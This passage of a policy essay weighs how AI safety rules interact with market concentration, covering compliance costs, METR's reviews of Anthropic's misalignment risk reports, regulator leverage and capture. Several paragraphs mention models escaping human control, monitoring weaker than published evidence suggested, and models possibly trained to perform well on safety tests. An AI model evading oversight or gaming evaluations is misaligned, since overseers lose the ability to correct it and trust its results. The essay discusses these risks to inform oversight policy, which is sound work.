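Safety rules can cause consolidation as well as benefit from it. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of a $5 billion research budget and 20 percent of a $50 million one. In the free-entry formula, N = √(S/F), the law adds $10 million to the fixed cost, F. The number of firms a market can support, N, then falls by 0.1 percent if each firm already spends $5 billion, but by about 9 percent if each spends $50 million.

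Anthropic's research compute costs about $17 billion a year, so such a law would hardly affect the number of labs at the frontier. It could drive out small specialists and some followers, which are the companies most likely to become new frontier labs.

Good estimates of compliance costs for frontier models are scarce. A study for the European Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, covered a different part of the AI Act, the duties for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. It estimated that a quality-management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Even the higher figure plus a year's maintenance is less than 1 percent of a €50 million budget. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft would cost much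 more, so $10 million is not absurd, but it is only an illustration.

Privacy law provides some evidence that rules shift business towards large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. The websites considered small suppliers riskier, an effect that an estimate of compliance costs would miss. Businesses might avoid small AI labs for the same reason.

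Lawmakers can limit the damage by exempting small developers. SB 53 exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its most demanding duties. If compliance cost $10 million, a developer just over that limit would pay 2 percent of its revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai both had revenue far below the limit in 2025. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a very powerful model and still count as small.

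The European threshold has the opposite fault. It ignores the developer's size, so a small company can trigger it with a training run that costs $12–24 million. A compliance bill of $10 million would add 40 to 80 percent to that cost. Raising the threshold would exempt such companies, but public testing facilities would lower their costs and still get their models tested.

### What close scrutiny of one lab can establish

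METR's reviews of Anthropic show what a regulator might learn if it had few labs to watch. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's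 methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had private access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for inspection, because someone who read only the published report would have been too reassured on an important point.

The overall conclusion also goes out of date quickly. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, each more capable model requires a new review. This review appeared on 20 October, assessed the risk as of three months earlier, and was followed in November by a considerably stronger model from Anthropic.

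For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions. In November, METR reviewed the section on automated research with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

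That disagreement is a reason not to let a lab decide alone when its limits apply. METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

Deeper access also made the findings harder for others to check, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. A public regulator would face the same problem,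 but it could still act on evidence it wasn't allowed to publish.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet properly audit the risk that a model might try to escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and a lab's training may have taught its models to do well on the available tests. Solving this requires better science rather than more inspectors per lab, and more openness between labs would probably speed up that science.

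Evaluators also need authority over the labs. Amodei has compared evaluators inside a lab with the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to lab employees, and no powers that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR's published criticisms suggest that it can be candid despite those ties. The objection about powers is stronger, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.

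### Punishing a lab that the state needs

Inspection achieves little if a government is afraid to act on the results. Auditing shows how a shortage of firms can cause this fear. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited most big American companies. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters. An indictment might have destroyed KPMG and left only three large firms. Prosecutors instead agreed to defer the charges, and KPMG paid $456 million.

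The government did act against one of the two leading labs when it ordered Anthropic's models withdrawn, but the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI's models remained available. With only one frontier lab, the same order would have left American companies and agencies without a frontier model. A threat to suspend a lab is more believable when customers have an alternative, so going from two labs to one could weaken a regulator even while giving it less to inspect.

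Willingness to punish can also depend on politics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was motivated less by worry about the model than by hostility to Anthropic, which had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude. Anthropic thinks that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration with a veto over releases can extract concessions, including over what models may say. If only two or three labs matter, an administration has fewer companies to intimidate.

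Companies can also shape the rules in their favour, which economists call regulatory capture. In April 2025, for example, the US government used chip controls to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. That summer, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, it agreed to allow sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which gave it a financial interest in the sales it had blocked.

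AI labs are trying to shape their own regulation, and a lab can sincerely want regulation while preferring the version that suits it. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the draft stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

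The same doubt applies to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Siegler reports that in July 2026 he suggested a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Such a body could give every lab the same tests and save each government from building its own team of experts. Its independence would depend on who paid for it, who appointed its staff and whether it could block a release. With only three labs, each would supply a large share of the body's money and expertise. Representatives of smaller developers, customers and the public would need enough votes to outweigh the labs.

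Even a regulator with firm control over the leading labs would have little control over followers abroad, especially those that publish their weights. No government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If such models trail the leaders by about seven months, keeping a dangerous ability out of the leaders' products delays its spread by only months. That delay can still be useful. When a new model can find security flaws in widely used software, for example, limiting access to it gives the software's makers time to fix them before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws.
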